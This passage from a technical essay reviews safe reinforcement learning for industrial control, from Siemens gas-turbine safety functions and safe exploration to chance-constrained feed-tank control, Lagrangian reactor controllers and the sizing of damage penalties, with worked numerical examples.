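The figures for the prompt backup policy show how large the errors could be. Suppose a controller has climbed to 0.75, 0.80 and 0.85 and recorded lowest rewards of 0.63, 0.56 and −0.23. It must now estimate the value for 0.90. A straight line through the last two points gives −1.03, and a quadratic curve through all three gives −1.75. Both are below the threshold of −1, so the controller would correctly stay away, but the true value is −10.82. With a threshold of −2, both estimates would have approved a climb that wrecks the turbine. (The real safety function fits a surface over fuel and humming together, so its errors would differ.)

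Randomness makes even accurate records less informative, because one successful retreat does not guarantee that the next will succeed. If one retreat in 1,000 from a certain region ended in damage, ten recorded retreats from that region would all end without damage 99% of the time. The altered Bellman equation uses the worst possible next state, but a program learning from records can use only the next states that appear in them.

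BurnSim has only two variables, one of which takes just 20 values. Five variables with 20 values each would give 3.2 million combinations, far more than the few thousand the map could handle. Clustering states reduces their number but hides differences between them, some of which might matter for safety.

### Working points on a real turbine

The 2008 paper ended with a plan to apply the method to a real plant. Hans's 2014 thesis describes how learning would fit into a turbine's control system, but it does not cover the work on safe exploration.

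In a real turbine, each burner splits its fuel into several streams, and the proportions affect how the gas burns. The learning controller in the thesis chooses only these proportions, called the working point. Lower-level conventional controllers reach and hold it. Hans considered those controllers already optimal and expected the gains to come from choosing better working points, because a learning controller can take more conditions into account than the operators' tables do.

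This arrangement limits what the learning controller can do, but the turbine's state is still hard to determine. In BurnSim, fuel and humming determine exactly what happens next. On a real turbine, measurements from one moment are usually not enough to predict this, so Hans added a program that combines them with earlier measurements to estimate the missing information. If that estimate left something out, a safety function could fail to distinguish a turbine that was about to vibrate from one that would stay quiet.

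A turbine also wears as it ages, so records of successful retreats can go out of date. In Hans's design, a separate program keeps producing new policies from recent observations. Each policy should differ only slightly from the last so that the turbine moves smoothly between them.

A person or program must also decide whether a new policy is good enough to use. Running it on the turbine is the easiest test, but it can be very costly. The alternative is to estimate its performance from records, but the estimate can be wrong if the records are sparse. Neural fitted Q-iteration found the optimal policy in BurnSim but was not reliable enough for autonomous control. Hans therefore trained several networks and combined their choices, for instance by a vote, and used a different kind of learning program to assess the resulting policies. On simulated test problems such as balancing a pole, the combined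 networks produced good policies more reliably.

### Limits on predicted vibration

A later Siemens patent, *Method for the computerized control and/or regulation of a technical system* (Brummel, Dull and colleagues, 2018), again describes exploration on a running turbine, but without a reward threshold. An exploration program proposes a small change to the action that the turbine's ordinary control system would take. A simulation model learned from the turbine's own data then predicts the states that would follow over a set period. If the predicted humming or nitrogen oxide emissions exceed fixed limits, the turbine carries out the ordinary action instead.

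When several changes pass the test, the engineers can favour safety by choosing the one that stays furthest from the limits, or favour exploration by choosing the one that comes closest to them. The inventors want the process to go unnoticed by the operator and trigger no alarms.

In this design, the reward still guides the search for good settings but no longer defines what is forbidden, so a change in the price of electricity would not change the vibration limit.

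The method depends on how far ahead the model predicts. In BurnSim with a separate limit of 7 on humming, for example, a climb to 0.90 sends the humming through 1.76, 3.00 and 4.80 to 7.20, even if the controller then cuts the fuel as fast as possible. A forecast that covered only the first three values would show no violation, so the method would allow the climb even though the turbine would already be beyond recovery. A longer forecast would reveal the problem if the model were accurate, but exploration takes the turbine into states where the model has the least data.

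### The turbines in service

Siemens' *Maschinenlernen*, a 2017 profile of the inventors Volkmar Sterzing and Steffen Udluft, reports that the company was piloting a learning controller, the Gas Turbine Autonomous Control Optimizer (GT-ACO), on large working turbines in the United States and South Korea. Udluft co-wrote the 2008 paper, and both men are among the inventors on the later patent.

Udluft says in the profile that the method had to learn from little data because a turbine would have had to run for about 100 years to supply the amount that reinforcement learning usually needed at the time. Sterzing recalls being surprised by how much better the turbine ran in the first test, but the profile gives no measurements.

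The controller has to balance emissions against vibration. Modern turbines mix fuel and air before burning them, which reduces nitrogen oxides but can cause rapid pressure fluctuations. A small pilot flame steadies the combustion but adds to the emissions. *Autonomous Tuning and Firing Temperature Control for Variable Engine Operating Conditions* (2018), a conference abstract about the second version of GT-ACO, describes a learning controller that continuously adjusts this balance. It moderates emissions while keeping vibration "within targeted limits", with no other changes to the combustion hardware.

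Siemens Energy's product page *GT Auto Tuner* describes a system with the same two main functions, combustion tuning and control of the turbine's inlet temperature. The company says the system cuts nitrogen oxide emissions by about 10%, reduces the need for seasonal retuning, and passed thorough tests at the Berlin turbine plant before going into use. The page gives no baseline, number of turbines or measurement period for the 10% figure.

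None of these accounts mentions a reward threshold, and no public source appears to show one in use on a working turbine. The European Patent Office granted Siemens the patent by Hans and colleagues in November 2012, and the first claim of the American version includes a minimum reward below which an action is impermissible. A patent protects the idea but doesn't show that Siemens uses it on its own machines. The "targeted limits" in the conference abstract sound closer to the later patent's limits on measured vibration, though the abstract does not explain how the controller enforces them.

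Siemens may also have avoided much of the exploration problem, because a controller that has finished learning does not need to try unknown settings. The product page describes a method that learns from collected data and a policy that is already trained when it joins the turbine's existing controls. The public accounts do not state whether the turbines in service still explore, how often operators had to intervene, or what happens when vibration approaches a limit. The reported benefits are therefore weak evidence of whether the 2008 method would have kept a real turbine safe.

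### Starting from a safe controller

Other researchers kept the idea of retreating to safety but changed how the controller decides when to retreat. García and Fernández start with a controller that is safe but performs poorly, copy its behaviour, and add small random changes to its actions. The designer sets the size of these changes. Up to a point, larger changes bring more improvement and more accidents.

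In their simulated car-parking task, small changes caused no collisions in 500 trials, but the car parked only slightly better than before. Changes a hundred times larger gave the highest total reward, with an average of 78.8 collisions, or nearly one trial in six. A further tenfold increase caused more collisions and reduced the reward. García and Fernández consider some failures inevitable if a controller is to improve on its starting point. That may be acceptable for a simulated car, but a turbine owner could hardly accept even a few such failures.

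They also found that a safe controller can stop being safe when conditions change. When they tripled the random disturbance in the steering, the copied controller kept hitting the wall even without exploratory changes. A backup policy faces the same risk if a turbine wears or its fuel changes, because the records that showed it was safe came from different conditions.

### Backups for the next few steps

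The 2008 method relies on one backup policy for every situation. Mannucci, van Kampen and colleagues (2016), in *A novel approach with safety metrics for real-time exploration of uncertain environments*, describe an alternative in which the controller looks for a new way back at every step. Before acting, it searches for a short series of actions that would bring the system close to a state it has already visited. If it can't find one, it doesn't take the action. (They describe the 2008 safety function as known in advance, but Hans and colleagues' controller learns it.)

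Their controller needs only upper and lower bounds on how the system might respond, not an exact model. The bounds make its predictions cautious, but the range of possible outcomes widens with every step. If humming could grow up to 10% faster than expected at each step, the upper bound after seven steps would be almost twice the best estimate. A controller using these bounds would reject many recoverable states. The approach also assumes that the controller gets a warning when a fatal state is near. In BurnSim, a warning based on the reward would come too late, because the reward at 0.90 is still high.

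*Safe Exploration Algorithms for Reinforcement Learning Controllers* (Mannucci, Van Kampen and colleagues, 2018) presents two versions of an algorithm, both tested in simulation. The basic version, SHERPA, avoided dangerous states in a simplified model of a four-rotor drone. The second, OptiSHERPA, scores actions by their safety and can handle systems with more complicated dynamics. Its test was controlling an aircraft's altitude.

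### Checking a policy in many possible plants

*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) deals more directly with uncertainty about the plant. The method draws several models that could each describe the real system, and the controller may try a new policy only if the policy respects the safety limit in every model. As data accumulate, the method corrects the models wherever they stray too far from the observations, so the controller can gradually attempt more.

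In the earlier relief valve example, this avoids the mistake of averaging. If the valve works in one sampled model but is stuck in another, a policy that depends on it fails in the second model, so the controller rejects the policy.

In simulations of a swinging pendulum and a pole on a cart, the method stayed within its safety limit throughout learning. A version that checked only the average model broke the limit in both tasks. Vignola and colleagues also tried the method on a real remote-controlled race car, which had to reach a goal behind a pile of tyres. They first trained the controller on recorded drives, then let it continue learning on the car. The controller improved on its starting policy and kept the penalty for collisions within the limit, while the average-model version had a higher penalty.

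The mathematical guarantee covers a particular kind of statistical model and may require a very large number of samples. The car experiment used a set of neural networks instead, so the car's good record is experimental evidence and does not follow from the proof. Like the 2008 method, this method also needs a safe initial policy.

Its safety limit is weaker than a reward threshold in one important respect. Because it applies to the expected total cost of a run, it can permit an occasional costly collision. Vignola and colleagues suggest limits on individual states as future work. They also divide learning into separate runs, so in practice someone has to reset the system by hand between them, but a turbine supplying electricity cannot return to its starting state after every trial.

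## Distillation feed tank: a cap on the probability of leaving the limits

If any chance of damage rules out a policy, random disturbances may leave a plant with no acceptable policy. In *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, Geibel and Wysotzki (2005) instead let the engineer set the largest acceptable probability of leaving the limits. They tested this on a simulated tank that feeds a distillation column. Their method, published three years before the Siemens work on reward thresholds, keeps damage out of the reward.

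### Why an explosion should not have a price

Geibel and Wysotzki give the example of a chemical plant that may explode if its temperature or pressure passes some threshold. The return measures the plant's yield. They think it inappropriate for the return to include the cost of an explosion as well, for example when human lives are affected.

They also make the practical objection that nobody can tell from the size of a penalty how likely an explosion still is, even though a large penalty generally produces a policy that avoids explosions. This probability depends partly on how much extra yield the dangerous settings offer, which differs from plant to plant.

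The practical complaint is the stronger of the two, because a cap on risk also trades safety against production. An engineer who accepts a one-in-a-million chance of an explosion accepts some chance of deaths in return for output. But a probability is easier to discuss than a penalty of 1,000 reward units, because people can compare the probability with accident records. A fixed penalty also allows more risk when the product becomes more valuable, and a cap does not.

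### Learning the risk separately

Geibel and Wysotzki use the name "error states" for the states a plant must not enter, which together make up a forbidden region. A run ends as soon as the plant enters one. The risk of a policy, written ρ, is the probability that the plant ever enters an error state while following it. The engineer chooses a cap ω, and the program looks for the policy that solves

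maximise V, subject to ρ ≤ ω

where V is the expected return.

To estimate ρ, the program records a second signal beside the reward. The signal is 1 on a step that enters an error state and 0 on every other step. Its total is therefore 1 for a run that ends in an error state and 0 for any other run, and the average total is the share of runs that fail. The program can learn the risk the same way it learns Q, as long as it does not discount the signal. With a discount factor of 0.95, a failure 14 steps away would count as only about half a failure.

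The program combines the two estimates into one score:

ξV − ρ

The weight ξ starts at 0, where the best policy is the one with the lowest risk. If even that policy's risk exceeds the cap ω, the program has found no acceptable policy. Otherwise it raises ξ a little, learns again starting from its previous estimates, and repeats until the risk exceeds ω. It keeps the policy with the highest value among those that stayed within the cap.

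Dividing the score by ξ gives V − ρ/ξ, the ordinary return minus a penalty of 1/ξ for entering an error state. The penalty remains, but the program calculates its size from the cap.

This search can miss good policies. Suppose a plant has three:

| Policy | Yield | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 90 | 1% |
| Middle | 93 | 3% |
| Bold | 100 | 6% |

With a cap of 3%, the middle policy is the best single policy. But it beats the bold one only if the penalty is above 233, and the cautious one only if the penalty is below 150. No penalty meets both conditions, so the program returns the cautious policy, which yields 3 units less. Choosing at random between the cautious policy (60% of runs) and the bold one (40%) would do better than the middle policy, with a yield of 94 at a risk of 3%. Geibel and Wysotzki rule out random choices, partly to keep the controller predictable, and acknowledge that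 their method generally finds acceptable policies rather than the best ones.

### A tank that overfills at the ideal flow

A distillation column separates a mixture by boiling it, and works best with a steady feed. The tank upstream absorbs changes in the inflow. In the simulation, the controller sets the outflow at each of sixteen steps. The ideal outflow is 0.8, and the reward is minus the squared difference from it. The level starts at 0.4 and must stay between 0.25 and 0.75. It changes according to

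new level = old level + 0.1 × (inflow − outflow)

The average inflow starts at 1.8, drops to 0.2 in the second half of the run and then rises to 1.2. Its mean over the whole run is exactly 0.8, so a constant outflow of 0.8 would on average bring the level back to 0.4. Before that, the level would climb to 0.74 at step 4 and fall to 0.32 at step 14.

The inflow at each step has a standard deviation of 0.05. Its deviations have a correlation of 0.95 between neighbouring steps, which falls by 0.05 for each further step apart, so a run that starts with high inflow tends to stay high. The sum of the first four deviations has a variance of 15 × 0.05², compared with 4 × 0.05² for independent noise. The level at step 4 then has a standard deviation of 0.0194. The limit is only 0.01 above the average, so the level is above it in 30.3% of runs.

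By step 14 the standard deviation has grown to 0.061. The average level is 0.07 above the lower limit, and the level falls below that limit in another 12.7% of runs. Few runs cross both limits, since one requires high inflow and the other low inflow, so the total risk is about 43%. If the noise were independent, the risk would be about 16%. An engineer who measured the size of the fluctuations correctly but overlooked their correlation would therefore underestimate the risk by more than half.

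### What compliance costs

To reduce the risk, the controller has to let out more liquid early and less later. It could set the outflow to 0.85 for two steps, 0.825 for two more, 0.775 for the next ten and 0.8 for the last two. This lowers the peak liquid level to 0.725 and raises the lowest level to 0.33, which cuts the risk from 43% to about 20%. The squared deviations from the ideal outflow add up to 0.0125.

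That is close to the result Geibel and Wysotzki report for an earlier optimisation method, from *Optimal operation of distillation processes under uncertain inflows* (Li, Wendt and colleagues, 2002). The table compares that method with two learned controllers, one that follows a fixed schedule, as the earlier method does, and one that responds to the measured level. The figures are total squared deviations, so lower is better.

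| Method | 80% of runs must comply | 90% of runs must comply |
|---|---|---|
| Optimised schedule, Li and colleagues | 0.0123 | 0.0484 |
| Learned schedule | 0.0104 | 0.0622 |
| Learned controller that measures the level | 0.00758 | 0.02 |

For the controller that measures the level, the figure of 0.02 corresponds to a typical deviation of about 4% from the ideal outflow. For the optimised schedule at the same compliance, the typical deviation is about 7%. Halving the permitted risk multiplies the cost by 2.6 for the controller and by 3.9 for the schedule.

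Most of the learned controller's advantage comes from measuring the level. Because the noise is so persistent, a high level early in a run suggests that the inflow will stay high, and the controller can adjust. The learned schedule has no such information, and at 90% it did worse than the earlier method. Solving the earlier optimisation again at every step with a new measurement would have made a fairer comparison, but Geibel and Wysotzki do not pursue that variant. The learning program is still more general, because it does not need the earlier method's assumptions of a linear system and normally distributed noise.

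Geibel and Wysotzki used this freedom in a harder version of the task, where the concentrations of two substances also had to stay within limits and the incoming concentrations followed one of two patterns at random. The lowest risk the program could reach was 6.2%, so it could not have met a 5% cap. They expected that more measurements, such as the inflow rates, would lower the risk.

### Why the variance of the return gave no warning

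Many methods for cautious learning avoid policies whose return varies widely or has a bad worst case. These methods would not rule out a constant outflow of 0.8 from the tank, because its return is 0, the highest possible value, in every run. However, the tank leaves its limits in 43% of runs under this policy.

Geibel and Wysotzki confirmed this with an algorithm by Neuneier and Mihatsch that has an adjustable level of caution. Changing that level had almost no effect, and the algorithm kept choosing the ideal outflow. A reward threshold would fail too, because a step that overfills the tank can receive the highest possible reward.

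### Choosing the cap

Geibel and Wysotzki leave the user to set the cap, ω, and give no method for choosing it. The caps they compare, 10% and 20%, would be too high for a plant that could explode, the example in their introduction. If the tank did one run a day, a 10% cap would allow about 36 violations a year.

Whether a 10% chance of leaving the limits is tolerable depends on what happens beyond them. If crossing a limit only sounds an alarm, and operators fail to respond correctly one time in ten, then about 1% of runs would reach the next layer of protection, provided the two failures are independent. If the limit is the rim of the tank, 10% is far too much. The cap also ignores how far and how long the level stays outside the limits, because the run ends at the first violation and the remaining steps add no penalty.

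The cap also does not apply while the program is learning. The program learns the risk by entering error states, so it would have to overfill a real tank repeatedly to learn how to avoid it. Bloor and colleagues point out that process plants typically must stay within their limits during training as well as afterwards.

Even the finished policy has no guarantee in advance. Learning at a fixed ξ is guaranteed to converge only under certain conditions, including a finite number of states. The tank's level is continuous, so the program used neural networks to estimate value and risk, and learning may then fail to converge. Across ten repetitions at 90% compliance, the standard deviation of the squared deviations was about a quarter of their average. Each learned policy therefore needs testing before use.

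### How many runs it takes to show a small risk

Geibel and Wysotzki tested each policy in 1,000 simulated runs. For a risk near 10%, the sampling error is about 2 percentage points either way, which is good enough for the tank. But 1,000 runs are too few for rare events, because a policy that fails once in 1,000 runs on average has a 37% chance of completing the whole test without a failure.

Petsagkourakis, Sandoval and colleagues (2020), in *Chance Constrained Policy Optimization for Process Control and Optimization*, allow for this by using a lower bound on the compliance rate instead of the observed rate. If all S test runs stay within the limits, the bound at 99% confidence is

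0.01^(1/S)

If all 1,000 test runs stay within the limits, an engineer can say with 99% confidence that the probability of staying within them is at least 99.54%. To show with the same confidence that the risk of leaving them is at most 1 in 10,000, the engineer would need about 46,000 runs without a failure, or 126 years at one run a day. Tests on this scale need a simulator, so the result applies to the simulated tank and not necessarily to the real one.

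Their method also gives the controller tighter limits than the real ones. In the tank at constant outflow, for example, 99% of runs have a level at step 4 no more than 0.045 above the average. The first estimate of the margin would therefore be 0.045, and the controller would use 0.705 as the upper limit. The program then adjusts the margins and retrains the policy until the lower bound on compliance is as close as possible to the target.

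Petsagkourakis and colleagues tried this on a simulated bioreactor in which microbes make a blue pigment. They set one limit on the nitrate concentration and another on the ratio of pigment to microbes.

| Model used for training | Required compliance | Without margins | With margins | Change in final product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known equations, uncertain parameters | 99% | 51% | 100% | −2% |
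| Model learned from eight runs | 95% | 24% | 97% | −11% |

The loss of product was larger with the learned model, even though the required compliance was lower. Some of the extra product made without margins came from breaking the limits, so a controller that stayed within them could not have produced it.

The confidence bound is valid for one policy tested on fresh runs. If a program tries a dozen margins and keeps the one that just passes, the chosen policy may have passed partly by luck, so it needs another test. The bound also doesn't account for errors in the model. A later study, *Safe Chance Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Batch Process Control* (2021), found small but clear differences between its learned model and the process it represented.

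### Learning from near misses

A small cap also makes learning harder. If a violation happens once in 10,000 runs, the risk signal is 0 in almost all of them, so the program has little to learn from. Tangri and Calliess (2026) make this criticism of Geibel and Wysotzki's signal in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, and add that estimates based on it become unstable as the permitted probability shrinks.

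They replace it with a safety cost that can grow before the limit is reached, and cap the probability that a run's total cost exceeds a set amount. They estimate only the mean μ and standard deviation σ of that total. Cantelli's inequality, which holds for any distribution with a finite variance, then says that the total exceeds μ + λ with a probability of at most

σ² / (σ² + λ²)

This uses a variance, but of the safety cost and not of the reward, so it doesn't share the blindness of the older methods.

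The drawback is a very wide margin. For a 1% cap, the inequality requires the mean to be 9.95 standard deviations below the limit, compared with 2.33 for a normal distribution. For the tank's level at step 4, the margin would be 0.19 instead of 0.045. At step 14, under a constant outflow, it would be 0.61, which is more than the whole permitted range.

Tangri and Calliess's method was the only one tested that reliably stayed within its cap during training in all three simulated benchmark tasks. They do not guarantee that every update will stay within the cap.

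### A learned penalty in a simulated nuclear plant

*A Safe Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for Supervisory Control of Power Plants* (Sun, Khairy and colleagues, 2024) applied a chance constraint to a simulated 320-megawatt reactor cooled by molten salt. The learning controller selected the plant's power level, and conventional PID controllers implemented it. The learning controller's reward was minus the squared difference between demand and supply. Two temperatures in the secondary circuit had to stay within limits, mainly to reduce wear from repeated heating and cooling.

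The method enforces the temperature limits with Lagrange multipliers, which are weights that the program adjusts. Whenever a temperature is outside its limit, the program subtracts a weight λ from the reward for that step. Each λ starts at 0 and rises as long as there are too many violations. It has the same role as 1/ξ in the feed tank, but Geibel and Wysotzki's program starts with the safest policy and gradually gives more weight to performance, while Sun and colleagues' program starts by following demand and adds caution later. Sun and colleagues' program therefore breaks the limits often in early training, which is acceptable only in a simulator.

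They compared learned multipliers with fixed ones in 30 test runs.

| Multiplier λ | Share of time outside a limit |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 37% |
| 0.2 | 9.2% |
| 0.3 | 0.39% |
| 0.4 | 0.33% |
| 0.5 | 0.49% |
| Learned | 0.15% |

The learned multipliers did best and spared the engineers a manual search, though several fixed values came close. However, the share of time spent outside the limits does not show how likely a run is to violate them. A run had 2,250 steps, so 0.15% is an average of about 3.4 steps per run. That average could come from every run briefly breaking a limit, or from a single run doing so for 100 steps.

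Sun and colleagues simplified the problem by restricting the expected number of steps outside the limits instead of the probability of ever leaving them. The probability can never exceed the expected number, so keeping the expected number below 0.01 would guarantee a risk below 1%. But an average of 3.4 steps doesn't limit the probability, because it is above 1.

Sun and colleagues trained the controller on a simplified model because one run of the detailed simulator takes days. When they moved it to the detailed simulator, they also had to restrict how fast it could change the power. The controller followed demand until a temperature came near its limit, then began to oscillate and destabilised other parts of the plant. They suspect that the simplified model, which was based on smooth changes in power, missed the reactor's response to abrupt ones. Nobody could run the detailed simulator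 46,000 times to confirm a small risk, because each run takes so long.

Lagrangian methods remain useful where an accurate model is hard to get. *Safe Greenhouse Climate Control Using Lagrangian-Constrained PPO with Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2026) prefers them to filters that check every action, because such filters typically need a very precise model of the system. It also argues that Lagrangian methods suit agriculture, where many constraints apply to totals over a long period. That argument is weaker for a pressure vessel. One violation can also do irreversible damage in a particle accelerator. *Reinforcement Learning in High-Energy Physics* (2026) reports that learning controllers for accelerators still rely mainly on penalties and restricted actions, and lists the lack of formal constraints as an open problem.

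Some work on process plants has moved towards checking individual actions. Bloor and colleagues describe a program that learns to predict the largest future violation of the plant's limits after each action, and chooses only among actions predicted to keep the plant within those limits by a margin. This resembles the safety function for gas turbines, but it predicts violations of separate limits instead of low rewards.

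### Plants that never stop

A cap on the risk per run does little to limit a plant's total risk over years of operation. If each run has a 10% risk and the runs are independent, the chance of at least one violation passes 50% after seven runs.

Cordiano, He and De Schutter (2026), in *Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints*, cap the probability of ever leaving the limits. Their method records whether the system has already left the limits and enforces the cap with a Lagrange multiplier. They prove that, when the model is known, the method converges to the best policy that satisfies the cap. For continuous systems, they approximate the solution with neural networks, and they tested this approximation on a numerical example.

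The probability of ever leaving the limits can be capped only if the chance of a first violation falls quickly enough over time. That can happen if disturbances are bounded or die away. In a feed tank whose inflow keeps fluctuating with normally distributed noise, every new run brings another chance of an extreme inflow, and the probability of an eventual violation approaches 100% under any controller. An engineer would have to set the cap for a fixed period, such as the time between inspections, and decide how much risk to accept in each period.

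## Polymerisation reactor: how large the penalty for damage must be

Given a cap on risk, a program can work out the penalty for damage, but engineers also commonly pick a large round number. In *Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction*, Durkin, Stolte and colleagues (2025) chose 1,000 for a simulated polymerisation reactor that can overheat. Whether such a number is large enough depends mostly on how long after a mistake the damage appears.

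### A reactor that heats itself

Polymerisation joins small molecules, called monomer, into long chains and gives off heat. In the simulation, solvent and monomer flow through a stirred tank of one cubic metre, and a small feed of initiator starts new chains. The reaction speeds up as the tank gets warmer, which produces more heat. If the cooling jacket cannot remove this heat, the temperature runs away. Durkin and colleagues put the start of a runaway at about 365 K (92°C), depending on the concentrations. The usual set-point is 350 K, only about 15 K lower.

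Every half hour, the controller adjusts the initiator feed and the coolant temperature. It measures the reactor's temperature and its concentrations of monomer and polymer, but not of initiator. According to the model's equations, nearly all the initiator leaves with the outflow before it reacts, so its concentration takes almost four hours to halve after the controller shuts the feed. Two reactors with identical readings can therefore hold different amounts of initiator, and perhaps only one of them is about to run away.

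The controller had three tasks. The first, start-up, was to raise the polymer concentration from 0 to 100 kg/m³ at 350 K. The second was to switch to a different grade of polymer, made at 355 K and 90 kg/m³, and the third was to switch back.

The program learned all three tasks by offline reinforcement learning, using only recorded runs and trying nothing on the reactor itself. For each task, Durkin and colleagues simulated 100 runs under PI controllers (PID without the derivative term) with randomly chosen settings. Runs with cautious settings failed to reach the set-point within 100 hours, while those with aggressive settings risked a runaway. The program had to combine the best parts of these runs.

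### What the −1,000 penalises

The reward for each step is

r = −1000 if e_T < −50, and otherwise r = Δe + b

Here e_T is the temperature error, and Δe is the total decrease in the polymer concentration and temperature errors since the last step. If the polymer error falls from 40 to 37 kg/m³ while the temperature error grows from 1 to 2 K, Δe is 3 − 1 = 2. The bonus b is at most 10, and the controller receives it only when the polymer concentration is within 2 kg/m³ of its set-point and the temperature is within 1 K of its own.

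Durkin and colleagues describe the limit as the reactor temperature dropping below −50°C, which they say represents thermal runaway. That must be a slip, because a runaway reactor is hot. Their formula applies the limit to the temperature error, e_T, rather than to the temperature itself. If the error is the set-point minus the reading, as is usual, then e_T < −50 means that the reactor is more than 50 K above its set-point. For a set-point of 350 K, the limit is 400 K.

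The penalty therefore applies 35 K above the temperature at which a runaway starts. If the cooling can't stop the reaction between these two temperatures, the reactor passes through supercritical states, as the gas turbine did at high fuel, and the controller receives the penalty long after its mistake.

The penalty would also allow a reward threshold of −500 to mark exactly the steps that end beyond the temperature limit, because no ordinary step could change the errors by hundreds of units. This removes the overlap between damage and poor performance that caused trouble in BurnSim, but only because the designer had already written the temperature limit into the reward.

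### Correcting each action before the plant carries it out

Durkin and colleagues trained controllers with two methods. Behaviour cloning copies the recorded actions. Implicit Q-learning estimates the value of recorded actions and favours those that turned out better than usual.

They then added a correction at run time. A separate neural network predicts a cost for each state and action, equal to the polymer error plus the temperature error. Before the reactor carries out an action a, the program shifts it a little in the direction that lowers the predicted cost:

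new a = a − η × (slope of the predicted cost at a)

The number η sets the size of the shift. An ordinary network's predicted cost can have several dips, so a downhill step may lead towards one that isn't the lowest. Durkin and colleagues restricted their network so that, in any given state, the predicted cost is a convex function of the action, meaning it is shaped like a bowl. Going downhill then always leads towards the lowest cost.

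Restricting the network to be convex made its predictions worse, with an average error of 2.20 compared with 0.47 for an ordinary network. But in the switch back to 350 K, corrections based on the convex network reduced the real cost more steadily. The two networks often gave opposite results on whether to warm or cool the jacket, so accurate predictions of cost did not guarantee good choices of action.

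The table gives average scores on a scale where 0 is the worst recorded run and 100 the best.

| Controller | Start-up | Switch to 355 K | Switch back to 350 K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded PI controllers | 39.4 | 52.6 | 41.4 |
| Behaviour cloning | 41.2 | 72.6 | 4.7 |
| Behaviour cloning, corrected | 66.2 | 80.8 | 66.9 |
| Implicit Q-learning | 98.6 | 89.0 | 88.4 |
| Implicit Q-learning, corrected | 96.7 | 90.4 | 88.9 |

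The correction greatly improved the weak controller and hardly changed the strong one. It did raise the strong controller's worst start-up score from 72.7 to 81.1, but it slightly lowered its average.

The cost used in the correction contains no temperature limit, although Durkin and colleagues call the correction a safety layer. It counts 1 K of temperature error the same as 1 kg/m³ of polymer error. When start-up begins, the polymer error is 100 kg/m³ and the temperature error is zero, so an action that cuts the polymer error by 5 kg/m³ lowers the cost even if it overheats the reactor by 4 K. The cloning controller overshot more with the correction than without it, but stayed within safe temperatures in every run of the switch back to 350 K. The correction would better fit the name "safety layer" if the cost rose steeply near 365 K, and Durkin and colleagues mention that costs could include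 such limits.

### A penalty missing from the records

In offline learning, the size of a penalty matters only if some recorded run incurred it. If none of the 100 start-ups passed 400 K, penalties of 1,000 and 1,000,000 would produce the same controller. Durkin and colleagues do not state how many runs passed the limit. *HOFLON* (2025), a later study of the same kind of start-up, describes some of its recorded runs as ones that "verge on unsafe", which suggests near misses more than runaways.

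Without examples of damage, an offline controller is safe only as long as it stays close to what the records cover. Staying close can be difficult, as *Uncertainty-Aware Hybrid Offline Reinforcement Learning with Online Action Selection* (2026) found in the start-up task. The recorded PI controllers reached the limits of their equipment early in the run, which froze their integral terms. Under the learned controller these terms kept growing, so the program had to estimate values for combinations that no record contained. The study removed the integral terms from the program's inputs.

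A controller that learns by trial and error incurs the penalty only by causing the damage. *Reinforcement Learning-based Control via Y-wise Affine Neural Networks (YANNs)* (2025) simulated a reactor modelled on the T2 Laboratories accident, in which the reactions release hydrogen and a second reaction runs away at high temperature. Each time the reactor passed 480 K, the program stopped the run and added a penalty of 100,000. Even with this penalty, the methods compared broke the limit between zero and nine times.

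### Why some finite penalty is enough

If learning works perfectly, the program finds the best possible controller for its reward. In *Safe Value Functions*, Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) asked when that controller is also safe.

The failure set is a forbidden region of states. The viability kernel contains every state from which some controller can avoid the failure set for ever. States outside the kernel are supercritical, a term now defined by the failure set instead of a reward threshold.

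Massiani and colleagues proved that a finite penalty p* exists above which the best controller never leaves the viability kernel and earns as much as any safe controller can. The proof assumes that the plant is deterministic, that rewards are bounded, and that the plant fails within a fixed number of steps, T, after leaving the kernel.

The argument compares the two sides of the kernel's boundary. If R is the highest reward available outside, the return from there is at most

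R(1 − γᵀ⁺¹)/(1 − γ) − pγᵀ

The first term is the most the controller can collect before failing. The second is the penalty, discounted because it is incurred up to T steps later. Raising p lowers this return without limit, but doesn't affect a controller that stays inside the kernel, since such a controller never incurs the penalty. Once p is large enough, leaving the kernel is worse than staying from every state inside it, and raising p further changes nothing there.

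p* depends heavily on the ordinary rewards. Massiani and colleagues simulated a simplified satellite that fails if it comes too close to the planet or drifts out of radio range. When they rewarded it only for resting at the target distance, any penalty above zero was enough. They then gave a reward of 1 whenever the satellite was near the target distance, whatever its speed. This meant a satellite could collect rewards while speeding past the target towards failure, and a penalty of 1 still gave some doomed states a higher value than recoverable ones. They needed a penalty of 111 to correct this. With a third reward, which punished high speed and the use of thrust, they needed 136.

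BurnSim's reward has the same flaw, since it keeps rising with fuel even as the turbine passes the point of no return. In both cases, the designer could use a smaller penalty if the reward were changed so that doomed states earned less.

### Slow damage needs a far larger penalty

Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, give a simpler bound. Their penalty C applies at every step after failure, for ever. Let H be the longest possible delay, in steps, between an unsafe action and failure, and let ordinary rewards lie between r_min and r_max. An unsafe action then leads to a return of at most

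[r_max(1 − γᴴ) − Cγᴴ]/(1 − γ)

because the controller collects the highest reward for H steps and loses C at every step after that. A controller that stays safe for ever receives at least r_min/(1 − γ). The safe choice is always better if

C > (r_max − r_min)/γᴴ − r_max

The table shows the calculation for rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor γ of 0.99. The last column gives the single loss at the moment of failure, C/(1 − γ), that is equivalent to losing C at every later step.

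| Delay H, in steps | C must exceed | Equivalent single penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.06 | 6 |
| 100 | 1.7 | 173 |
| 500 | 151 | 15,120 |

If the controller acts once a minute, 500 steps take just over eight hours. At 2,000 steps, or about a day and a half, C would have to exceed 500 million. Corrosion, fouling and metal fatigue can take much longer, so a penalty at the moment of breakdown is a poor way to prevent them.

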